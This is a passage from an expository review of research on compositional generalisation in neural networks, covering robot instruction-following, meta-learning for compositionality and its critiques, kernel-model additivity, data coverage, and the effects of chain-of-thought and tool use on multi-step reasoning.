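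1. The model forms a skill representation from the image of the blue cube and the new instruction.
2. CRAFT combines this with the state from a demonstration of putting a green cube on the green plate.
3. The model predicts a movement, and training adjusts the skill representation until the prediction matches that demonstration.

The skill representation must therefore come to mean "put it on the green plate", whichever cube the robot is holding.

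CRAFT also includes cases where the new instruction should make no difference yet. If the robot is still reaching for the blue cube, an instruction that names a different plate should not affect its movement. Training π0.5 only on these cases gave 0.4% success on held-out pairs, probably because a model that ignores the instruction already gets them right. Training only on cases where the movement should change gave 14.7%, and training on both kinds of case gave 84.2%.

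On a real robot, CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 trials with held-out pairs, compared with 9 of 60 for standard fine-tuning. These are large gains, but the researchers did much of the work of dividing the tasks into parts. They used another model to label the skill in each part of a demonstration and assumed that the skills always came in the same order. The altered instructions also named combinations missing from the demonstrations, so "held out" here means only that the model never saw the movements.

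### Results from November 2026

In a study dated November 23, 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, used a different kind of model. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that reasons in words before it answers, and trained it on LIBERO by reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. Before each movement, the model looks at the camera images, reasons about the task and chooses the next position of the robot's hand. The researchers compared it with published results for π0.5:

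| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects swap positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |

π0.5 was better on the standard tasks, and its average on LIBERO-Plus was only 11.2 percentage points lower. But it almost always failed when a familiar scene came with a new instruction, usually because it carried out the old task. The reasoning model lost 17 points on that test, so the near-total failures of 2025 do not apply to robot models in general.

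Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating demonstrations may explain π0.5's failure, while the reasoning model kept its earlier ability to read an instruction and a scene. Reasoning mattered, since that model's success on standard LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when it reasoned more briefly. But the reasoning model is about eight times as large as π0.5 and had different pretraining, so comparing the two does not isolate the cause.

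The reasoning model also improved on tasks it had not practised. After training on three of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, it completed 39.0% of the tasks in the fourth group, which has the longest tasks, up from 0.4%. This is some evidence that it could combine learned skills. Better control of the arm probably accounts for part of the gain, since the original model had completed only about 2% of even the shorter tasks.

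Two general-purpose models from OpenAI did slightly better on standard LIBERO. With maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 76.2%. Tang and colleagues gave the models no demonstrations, so neither could have learned a routine for each scene from this study. Their scores are therefore better evidence of following instructions than π0.5's higher score. However, Tang and colleagues did not report how the two models handled a new task in a familiar scene.

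## Does training on many small tasks teach a network to compose?

Training on many small tasks teaches a network to handle some new combinations, but not reliably. After training on 100,000 small invented languages, a standard Transformer could learn another one from 14 examples and then answer new questions about it roughly as accurately as people. But in later tests, a network trained this way failed on some commands even though it handled each of their parts correctly on its own.

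Five years after their SCAN tests, Lake and Baroni introduced this training method, called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They presented the results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. In an ordinary SCAN experiment, "jump" always means the same thing, so a network can store its meaning in the weights. In MLC, the meanings change from one task to the next, so the network must infer them from a few examples each time.

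### How an episode works

Each small task is an "episode". Training repeats these steps:

1. A program invents a grammar in which four words stand for colours and three are functions, which repeat or rearrange the colours of neighbouring words.
2. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 study examples, each an instruction with its correct sequence of colours, and ten queries.
3. The network receives all the study examples and one query as a single input, and outputs a sequence of colours.
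4. The training algorithm compares this output with the correct one and adjusts the weights.

The next episode has a different grammar. In symbols, training looks for the weights w that maximise the average, over all training episodes, of

log P(correct output | query, study examples, w)

The researchers then freeze the weights, so the network can learn a new language only from the study examples in its input.

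Training also uses each study example as a query, which gives the network practice in finding and copying an answer that is already in its input. When Willkomm and colleagues left out these queries, the Transformer's accuracy on new queries fell from 95% to 69%.

The main test used a language like this one:

| Instruction | Correct output |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| zup | YELLOW |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
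| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

Here "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what is on either side of it. The study examples show "zup" only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. To answer "zup fep", the network has to apply "fep" to a word it has never seen next to a function.

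### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people online, who could see the study examples while they answered:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any study example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one colour for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the researchers, to imitate people, replaced about a fifth of the correct answers in training with typical human mistakes. A network that reproduced this mixture would be right about 80% of the time. The best of ten training runs is more informative. It produced a network that got every query right when it gave its most probable answer instead of a random sample. Unlike the people, however, the network had practised on thousands of similar languages.

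### Results on SCAN and COGS

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni made episodes by shuffling the meanings of the existing words. These are the accuracies, with an ordinary Transformer for comparison:

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |
| COGS, familiar structures with new words or word combinations | 93.9% | 99.1% |

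Shuffling probably helps in the same way as the extra verbs that Patel and colleagues added to SCAN, by showing the network many words in the same role.

MLC scored 0% on SCAN's length split and on three types of COGS sentence with new structures. Shuffling gives practice with new meanings, but not with longer outputs or unfamiliar structures. Lake and Baroni treat these as failures of productivity rather than systematicity, and leave them to future work.

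### Was the test really new?

A query such as "zup fep" is a combination that does not appear in the study examples of its own episode, but it is a familiar kind of problem because the network has practised applying functions to isolated words thousands of times in training. Success may therefore show only that the network has learned this distribution of tasks. Lake and Baroni accept this limitation and say that MLC alone will not let a standard network generalise to episodes unlike those in training.

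Many of the test episodes closely resembled training episodes. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared the 200 validation grammars with the training grammars, ignoring which word had which meaning, and found that 179 used a set of three functions that had already occurred in training. A later count by Willkomm and colleagues found 178. Of the rest, 21 combined familiar kinds of function in a new way, and only one contained a kind of function absent from training.

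The average score also hides large differences between queries. The Transformer that Willkomm and colleagues trained scored 95.2% overall, but only 74.0% on the small share of queries whose main function joined two phrases of any length.

The language in the human experiment was an exception, because Lake and Baroni excluded every training grammar that matched it, even with different words and colours. The network therefore could not have memorised that language's set of three functions, although the training program could still produce functions of each kind.

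### Do people learn to compose in the same way?

Russin and colleagues agree that the test episodes were familiar, but question whether this makes the network different from people. They distinguish a slow learning process, which adjusts the weights over many episodes, from a fast one, which happens as the network processes the study examples. The slow process generalises only to familiar kinds of episode, but it can produce a fast process that handles new combinations within an episode.

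Human compositionality could have a similar origin, with evolution or years of experience as the slow process. If so, people would also compose only in areas their history had prepared them for. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may improve their compositional skills through practice, though they don't consider MLC a realistic model of childhood.

Russin and colleagues extend the argument to large language models. Predicting the next word often requires learning something from the preceding text, such as the meaning of an invented term, so ordinary pretraining may already contain many small tasks of this kind. The prompt heavily affected whether one of OpenAI's older models solved the problems in a compositional SCAN test. It scored 16.7% with a standard prompt and 99.7% with prompts that led it from simpler problems to harder ones.

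This reply is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. If it is right, people will also fail on tasks sufficiently unlike anything in their experience, but researchers have not yet given people the tests that later exposed the networks' weaknesses. The reply also covers only unfamiliar kinds of task, so it does not explain why a network would make erratic mistakes on the kind it has practised.

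### Twice, thrice and episode 133

Woydt and colleagues looked for such mistakes by giving one of Lake and Baroni's trained networks the original validation episodes and sampling ten answers to each query. On the three worst episodes, the network was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time.

In the worst of these, episode 133, "gazzer" meant "repeat three times" and "fep" meant "repeat twice". Several study examples showed what "gazzer" did, but "fep" occurred in only one, where it followed "gazzer" and the answer was six circles of one colour. Since "gazzer" produces three circles, "fep" must double them. The network often repeated the colour three times when the query contained "fep".

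The network also grouped words inconsistently. "A before B twice" could mean "A before (B twice)" or "(A before B) twice", and a study example with "thrice" pointed to the first reading. Some of the network's mistakes fitted the first reading and others fitted the second.

The network in this test was apparently the version trained partly on human-like mistakes, so random samples of its answers should include some errors. That training does not explain the result on episode 133, because Willkomm and colleagues found accuracies of 37% to 42% on it for all five networks they checked, including one trained without such mistakes. There is no human score for comparison, because the experiment with people used a single grammar.

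Woydt and colleagues propose several criteria for a successful system:

- It should consistently avoid unsystematic errors. A system that always groups words in the wrong way is making a systematic error, which is less serious than switching between groupings for no apparent reason.
- Researchers should examine its internal representations or test it on many kinds of out-of-distribution episode.
- It should contain symbolic representations, and be able to check its rules against the examples and correct them.

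The first criterion is useful for deciding what to look for in wrong answers. The ability to check rules also seems relevant to episode 133, where comparing a guess about "fep" with the single study example would have exposed the error. The requirement for symbolic representations is harder to justify from these results because they concern only the network's answers.

### Small changes to the original test

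Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the most accurate network, which was trained without deliberate human-like mistakes. They kept the grammar and study examples from the human experiment, but wrote 100 new queries and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

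One difficult query was equivalent to "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", for which the correct answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. The network got it right in 46% of cases, although it could handle the same query with "zup" in place of "dax". Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the study examples. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, even though the colours are arbitrary labels.

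In an email exchange, Lake suggested shuffling the study examples in case the network had trouble with that particular order, which was reasonable because training had shuffled them too. With shuffling, accuracy on the difficult query rose from 46% to 64%, or from 70% to 86% if another plausible grouping of the words also counts as correct. The fixed order was therefore part of the problem, but a learner that had worked out the rules should not depend on the order of the examples.

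Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the function that repeats a colour three times. Functions in the training grammars always referred to their arguments between two and eight times in total. The network could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times, or even copy the answers to study examples that did so. Lake and Baroni's caveat about unfamiliar episodes covers this failure. But when the researchers trained a new network without functions of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training had included shorter and longer functions. A person who understood "three times" and "five times" could presumably learn "four times" easily.

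### Right parts, wrong whole

Willkomm and colleagues report the result that is hardest to reconcile with a general rule for combining functions. They used a function f, which reverses the order of its two arguments, and a function g, which keeps them in order. The study examples showed each function separately and in both mixed pairs, and these examples fully determined the correct answers.

The Transformer answered queries with three reversing functions perfectly. When the functions alternated, it almost always failed:

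| Query | Both parts correct when asked separately | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|
| f, g, f | 98.8% | 0% |
| g, f, g | 100% | 2.6% |

The separate questions covered the inner part of the query, and then the outer step with the correct inner result filled in. On the full f-g-f queries, about 80% of the Transformer's answers matched the output of three reversing functions, so it had apparently defaulted to repeating one function.

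The lengths and functions in this test were all within the training range, so Lake and Baroni's caveat does not apply to this failure. But training may have included few queries of this kind, since 76.5% of training queries used at most one function. Training on more of them might well improve the score.

Willkomm and colleagues respond that practising this combination would teach the network one more pattern but not how to derive new ones. In 2025, Irie and Lake proposed "incentives and practice" as a general way to overcome the classic weaknesses of neural networks. A good test of that proposal would be to train a network on a wider range of combinations and see whether such failures disappear or just move to combinations that are still rare.

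### From words to grids

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied MLC to grid puzzles like those in ARC. In one episode, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects might flip, and objects that share the grid with a certain grey shape might grow upwards. An object that meets two or all three of these conditions undergoes each of the corresponding changes.

The network receives 12 study examples, two for each single condition and two for each pair. It must then produce the correct grid for an object that meets all three conditions. The five kinds of change (moving, rotating, reflecting, extending and recolouring) give ten possible sets of three. The test used sets whose three kinds never occurred together in the training queries, so it is stricter than most of the original validation episodes, which reused familiar sets of functions.

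The researchers trained a network with 5.7 million weights on about 83,000 episodes and compared it with much larger language models. In an easier version of the task, the study examples already showed all three changes together:

| Model | Examples show all three changes | Examples show only single changes and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
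| 8-billion-weight model specialised in ARC | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same model after training on the test puzzles' study examples | not tested | 78.2% |
| MLC network | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The MLC network averaged 86.7% on the harder version across four data splits, and reached 88.1% on a dataset with more directions and colours.

These results show that a small network can learn to combine changes in sets it has not practised, but they are weaker evidence that large models cannot. The MLC network had practised on tens of thousands of puzzles with the same layout and could learn from them that the changes add up, while the general-purpose models had to infer this from 12 examples in a prompt. Extra training on the study examples alone raised the specialised model's score from 0.7% to 78.2%. The general-purpose models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about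 current systems.

### Why the pairs mattered

Mondorf and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what the network depended on:

| Version | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over four data splits |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% | 6.0 points |
| No practice in copying study examples | 69.1% | 9.2 points |
| No study examples of single changes | 75.3% | 13.0 points |
| No study examples of pairs | 21.0% | 19.1 points |

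The drop to 21% suggests that the network relied on examples that already combined most of the changes in the answer. If it had learned each change and a general rule for combining them, the single-change examples should usually have been enough. The number of examples cannot explain the drop, because removing the single-change examples also left six examples and caused a drop of only about 11 points.

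The amount of overlap with familiar examples seems to matter, as with Camposampiero and colleagues' image models. A set of three changes shares two with the nearest two-change example, but only one with a single-change example.

Mondorf and colleagues suggest that combining three changes directly is harder than adding one to a familiar pair. Pairs may also provide information that single changes do not, because the order of the changes can matter. Extending a horizontal bar of two cells upwards and then rotating it gives a square, while rotating it first and then extending it upwards gives a vertical bar of three cells. Unless the order was the same in every episode, the network would have needed the pairs to work it out.

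The 21% average is also imprecise. There are only ten possible sets of three kinds of change, and each test set contained about 8.5% of the episodes, so each split probably tested just one or two of those sets. The large variation between splits suggests that how much the network needed pairs depended heavily on which changes it had to combine.

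## Under what conditions do networks generalise compositionally?

Standard networks can generalise compositionally when each primitive appears in the training data in enough different combinations and those combinations are linked together. Writing out intermediate steps also helps a great deal, because a new sequence of operations can consist entirely of familiar steps. Most of the evidence comes from invented tasks, and much of it from small networks, because researchers know exactly what the training data contain in those cases.

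### Adding up the parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out what kernel models must do with a combination held out of training. Kernel models are a simplified kind of network that keeps its internal features fixed and learns only how much weight to give each one. Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel models, and so do networks that start training with large random weights.

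They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so that a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. Under this assumption, they proved, the model can only add up values. For an input with parts z₁ and z₂, its output is

seen pair: f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

held-out pair: f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

The value f₁₂ is specific to one pair, so the model can use it to store any answer for a pair seen in training, but a held-out pair has no such value. When an input has more than two parts, the sum also includes a value for every smaller group of parts that occurred together in training. For a small blue triangle, the sum might include a value for "small triangle". Lippl and Stachenfeld call this behaviour conjunction-wise additivity.

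Here are two tasks, each with three training cells and one held-out cell:

| | Sum task, with C | Sum task, with D | XOR task, with C | XOR task, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 (held out) | 1 | 0 (held out) |

If the model fits the training cells with the values of the parts alone, its answer for B with D has to be

(A with D) + (B with C) − (A with C)

For the sum task, this gives 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, which is correct. XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is true and 0 otherwise. For XOR, the additive rule gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, but the correct answer is 0. "Push book" resembles the sum task because the motion depends only on the verb and the target only on the object.

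The XOR example is a little unfair, since nothing in the three training cells implies that the fourth should be 0. Lippl and Stachenfeld give a better one, in which the training data do settle the answer. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model must judge whether two items belong together. Anyone who learns that A goes with B and B with C can infer that A goes with C. But for held-out pairs, an additive model's scores always satisfy

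score(A, C) + score(D, F) = score(A, F) + score(D, C)

because both sides add up the same four values. The pairs on the left belong together and should score high, while those on the right do not and should score low, so the model cannot get all four right. It can learn an ordering, where A > B and B > C imply A > C, because it can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other.

### Partial memorisation and a misleading context

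Even when addition is the right rule, a kernel model may learn it imperfectly. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, each part has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the model must add the values of two parts. The training set contains every pair in which at least one value is 0. The model got all of these right, but its answers to held-out pairs were two-thirds of the correct sum, so it gave 2 instead of 3 for the values 1 and 2.

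Training favours solutions with small weights, and spreading an answer over several values keeps the weights small. The model therefore stores part of each training answer in the pair's own value, which is missing when the pair is new. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. It multiplies the correct answer by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of different partners a value has in training. S, which is at most 0.5, measures how strongly the model's features represent single parts rather than whole pairs. When S = 0.4, m is 0.67 with one partner and 0.89 with four.

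The formula comes from a trade-off. Suppose the model has to produce v with each of p partners. If the part itself contributes g, each pair's own value has to supply the remaining v − g, and the total cost in squared weights is

g² / S + p(v − g)² / (1 − 2S)

This is lowest when g = mv. Each additional partner adds another pair to memorise but doesn't make the part's own contribution any harder to represent, so more partners push the model towards using the part. The same reasoning may help explain why extra verbs improved results on SCAN's "jump" test.

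The other failure is a shortcut bias. In this task, a context determines which of two features decides the category:

| Feature 1 indicates | Feature 2 indicates | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| category 1 | category 1 | 1 | 1 | training |
| category 1 | category 2 | 1 | 2 | training |
| category 2 | category 2 | 2 | 2 | training |
| category 2 | category 1 | 2 | 1 | test |

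A model that always answers 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2 gets four of the six training cases right and both test cases wrong. An additive model can solve the task by storing values for context-feature pairs. Whether it does depends on how strongly its features represent those pairs. Some kernel models got every test case right, while others got every one wrong because they relied on the context and memorised the exceptions. When Lippl and Stachenfeld left fewer combinations out of training, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of models succeeded.

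Lippl and Stachenfeld then tested ordinary deep networks, which can change their features during training. They used a convolutional network for pictures of handwritten digits, and a residual network and a vision Transformer for small photographs. Nothing forced these networks to add values, but an additive model still predicted their answers well. The networks' sums were too small but became more accurate as the number of partners grew. On the context task, the networks did better than chance in the easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest, much like Ahn and colleagues' video models when each object had only one verb.

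These tests used only tasks that addition can solve, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models. They also note that other ways of learning could overcome the limits of kernel models. The theory is therefore a good guide to what a network will do by default, but it does not set a limit for all networks.

### Training examples have to connect the parts

Adding up the values of parts gives reliable answers for new combinations only if the training examples determine how those values relate. Suppose a training set pairs "lift" and "push" with "cup" and "book", and "pull" and "drop" with "pencil" and "ball", but never mixes the two groups. Adding 1 to the values of "lift" and "push" and subtracting 1 from those of "cup" and "book" leaves every training answer the same, but raises the answer for "lift pencil" by 1, so the data don't determine which answer is right. Including "lift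 pencil" in the training set would determine its answer and the answers for all other pairs that cross the two groups.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues introduced this requirement as connected support in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (2023). The support of a training distribution is the set of combinations that can occur in it. They studied networks that build their weights by mixing modules. If one group of modules never occurs with any of the others, two different sets of modules can produce exactly the same training data, and no learner can tell which set produced it.

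Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, show that a network that already has the right rule for combining parts, and fits its training data perfectly, will be right on every new combination if the data meets two conditions. Every value of every part must occur in training (compositional support), and the examples must vary enough to reveal what each part contributes (sufficient support). For example, if one shape in a picture hides another, every pixel of the hidden shape must be visible in at least some pictures.

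Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with networks that draw two coloured shapes from a description of each. In the main training set, one shape could vary freely while the other kept a standard appearance. One network drew the whole picture at once. The other had a separate subnetwork for each shape and a built-in rule for placing one on top of the other. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average picture, and negative for anything worse:

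| Training pictures | Network | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | single | 0.931 |
| One shape varies at a time | single | −0.500 |
| One shape varies at a time | separate subnetworks | 0.951 |
| The same, with some settings missing | separate subnetworks | 0.895 |
| Shapes so close that one always hides part of the other | separate subnetworks | 0.589 |

The single network scored 0.948 on new pictures like those in its training set, so it had learned to draw both shapes. It could not combine them in new ways because it had seen a varied shape only next to a standard one. Much of the other network's success came from its designers, who supplied the rule, as with Camposampiero and colleagues' image models. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, since one version that broke the second condition still scored 0.979.

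### Can an ordinary network find the rule by itself?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that an ordinary network can do without such a built-in rule if its training covers enough combinations. Their main task uses a "hyperteacher", a system with M modules that mixes up to K of them into a small network:

answer = Ω × ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

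Here x is the input, each Θ is the grid of weights in one module, and each z is the amount of that module in the mixture. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final layer that all tasks share. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, before counting the different amounts. A second network receives x and a description of the mixture, and must learn to reproduce the hyperteacher's output.

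Computing each module's answer separately and adding the answers would not work here, because the ReLU is applied after the modules are mixed. If one module contributes 1 and another −2, their separate answers are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−2) = 0, which add up to 1, but the mixture gives ReLU(1 − 2) = 0.

The learners were multilayer perceptrons, simple networks with no special design for composition. They did better on held-out mixtures as the number of training mixtures grew. The number they needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible mixtures, so the share they had to see fell. Larger networks also did better when there was enough data, even though they could memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where an agent had to combine several preferences, and Transformers needed fewer training mixtures than perceptrons did.

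They also proved that a perceptron can imitate any hyperteacher with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every mixture would take exponentially more. This may be why large networks learned the general solution, but the proof doesn't show that training will find it.

The content of the training mixtures mattered as well as their number. Leaving out a module or breaking connected support hurt performance. Having a few very common modules did not, but having a few rare ones did, perhaps because a network can memorise the few mixtures that contain a rare module.

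### What could the researchers read from the activations?

Redhardt and colleagues also tried to recover the modules of each task from inside the network, using a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. For comparison, they applied a decoder to the task description itself. These are the R² scores for 16 modules and up to three per task:

| Task description | Decoded from description | Decoded from third layer | Answers to held-out tasks |
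|---|---|---|---|
| The amounts themselves | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| An instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Scrambled by a fixed network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and answers | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

When the description consisted of examples, a linear decoder could recover the modules from the third layer but not from the description itself, so the network had evidently computed which modules the examples came from. Conversely, some networks received the amounts in plain form but failed on new tasks, and their deeper layers had lost this information. A plain description of the parts is therefore not enough to make a network compose, which Lippl and Stachenfeld also concluded from their kernel models.

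In four existing image generators, the kinds of scene whose parts were easiest to decode also tended to be the ones the generators drew correctly. This correlation could arise because some scenes are simpler, and so easier both to decode and to draw.

### How quickly does the need for data grow?

Chang and colleagues defined coverage differently, using their task in which two hidden rules combine three symbols and a network can learn which openings are interchangeable. Coverage is the set of inputs reachable from the training examples by swapping openings that have matched at least k times and never mismatched. In an earlier version of the paper, they called this limit on generalisation the coverage principle.

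The networks' failure outside coverage is unsurprising, because both hidden rules were random tables and no learner could predict an entry without evidence about it. The results inside coverage are more informative. With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test input with k = 1, but one match was not enough evidence in practice, and the network needed about 20,000 examples before it could answer all the test inputs.

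Chang and colleagues proved that, for a task with n symbols, the number of training examples must grow roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k increases. In experiments it was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplied the required data by about 4.8. For a task with three hidden rules instead of two, the exponent was 2.58, so doubling the number of symbols multiplied the required data by about six. The exponent hardly changed between networks of 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. Larger networks might still need fewer examples overall, because the exponent describes only how fast the requirement grows.

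Some tasks remained difficult even with most of the possible examples in the training data. In (a + b) × c, the openings 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are interchangeable because both give 5 × c. In (a + b) × b × c, b also affects the answer directly, so the same openings give 20 × c and 15 × c. When Chang and colleagues let the second symbol affect the answer directly in this way, the network still failed on many new inputs after training on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible examples. Very long training brought accuracy to 96%, but the network then stored a different version of each intermediate value for each second symbol, instead of one value that it could reuse.

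### More data or more variety?

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the coverage of combinations separately. It concluded that vision models generalise because the data is more diverse, not just because there is more of it. Redhardt and colleagues' findings largely agree, despite the title of their paper, because they increased the amount of data by adding new mixtures, which also made it more diverse. Neither result suggests that more examples of the same combinations would help, and in COGITAO, up to a million examples of three operations did not.

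In robotics, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports 85.1% success on held-out commands with a vocabulary of six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but 29% with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. Training used a third of the possible commands in both cases, which was 60 for the larger vocabulary and 16 for the smaller. The smaller training set therefore had both fewer commands and less variety, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

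Studies disagree more about network size. Redhardt and colleagues saw steady gains from larger networks, while Chang and colleagues saw no change in the exponent, and Patel and colleagues' larger networks tended to do worse on SCAN. This may be because size helps only when the data already favour a general rule over memorising. Networks also had less to gain from a general rule on Chang and colleagues' random tables than on a hyperteacher, whose modules all combine in the same way.

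How well a network generalises also depends on how the test questions differ from those in training. In *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to answer questions about grids of coloured letters, such as "if there is a pink t, where is the blue z?" Deeper and larger Transformers did better on new combinations of familiar questions, but not on questions with a more complex structure than any in training.

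All of these networks learned from scratch on artificial tasks or small image datasets, except the image generators, which Redhardt and colleagues did not train. Large pretrained models may have been trained on so many combinations that coverage is less of a problem, but nobody can check this without knowing their training data.

### What changes when a model writes out its steps?

Models that write out each intermediate result don't need to have seen as many whole combinations in training as models that answer directly. Five operations can form nearly two million sequences of nine, but a step-by-step model only needs to apply one operation at a time. It adds each result to its input and uses the same weights for the next step, whereas a direct model has to compute the whole sequence in a single pass.

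Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for written intermediate steps.) The operations reversed, rotated, duplicated, deduplicated or substituted symbols in a string. The table shows accuracy on sequences of three and nine operations:

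| Training sequences | Three operations, with steps | Nine operations, with steps | Three operations, direct | Nine operations, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 91.8% | 22.3% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| Three operations | 99.3% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 5.1% |
| Three or five operations | 100% | 90.4% | 51.0% | 5.7% |

The model could even combine an operation with others after practising it only by itself. When "reverse" never appeared with other operations in training, accuracy on nine operations was 87.1% with steps and 5.5% without. For "duplicate", the figures were 66.7% and 3.4%.

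Liang and colleagues proved that the error on a whole sequence is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps. The constant depends on how much text each step contains but not on the number of steps. The result assumes that test steps resemble training steps, and a further term allows for any difference.

That difference seems to have mattered. A model that gets 91.8% of three-operation sequences right is about 97% accurate at each step. At that accuracy, it would get about 77% of nine-operation sequences right, but it got only 22%. Longer sequences probably made each step less familiar, since they began with a longer list of operations, and repeated duplication could produce longer strings. Training on sequences of three operations gave the model practice in moving from one step to the next, which may be why it helped so much.

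The format of the steps also mattered. At each step, the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operations, so the next step looked much like an ordinary single-operation problem. Without this record, accuracy on seven operations fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. The record may also explain why Liang and colleagues' model could use an operation in new positions, since it always carried out the next operation on the list, whereas Ramesh and colleagues' step-by-step model failed as soon as a mapping moved to an unfamiliar position. But Liang and colleagues' model had also been extensively pretrained, unlike the earlier one.

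Chang and colleagues found that writing out intermediate steps greatly reduced the data needed. For the task with three hidden rules, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and it was nearly the same for tasks with two, three or five rules. However, the steps did not fully solve the problem that arose when one symbol affected the answer in two ways. A network can write down the correct intermediate value and still base its next step partly on the original symbols, which remain in its input, so it may not treat the same value the same way everywhere.

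### When a single answer takes thousands of operations

Written reasoning can also fail on familiar operations if there are too many of them. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. The formula combines all its terms with XOR. In a given example, each term is on or off, and a term that is on has the value 1 if three particular bits are all 1.

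The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples. For each example, it has to cancel out the known terms to find the next term's value. If two known terms have the values 1 and 0 and the formula's output is 1, the next term must be 1 XOR 1 XOR 0 = 0. The model then has to work out which three of the 12 bits the next term uses. A random guess would be right one time in 220.

The researchers tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with high reasoning effort. Neither is its developer's newest model. The table shows how often each found the next term, with and without the ability to run code:

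| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Server errors ended another four of Sol's attempts with code.)

The models always received the correct earlier terms, so their own earlier mistakes could not have caused the failure. But using all 32 examples means evaluating about 4,000 terms when 255 terms are known, compared with about 240 when 15 are known. The collapse therefore suggests that the models could not carry out a familiar procedure reliably for that long, rather than that they did not understand how the parts combined. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' results, which covered sequences of at most nine operations and already showed some decline.

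Running the code mattered more than having written it. After two smaller Qwen3 models had used a program to solve a step with 31 known terms, Koplow and colleagues left the program visible but stopped the models from running code. On the next step, neither model got more than 0.4% right, even with three chances to revise its answer.

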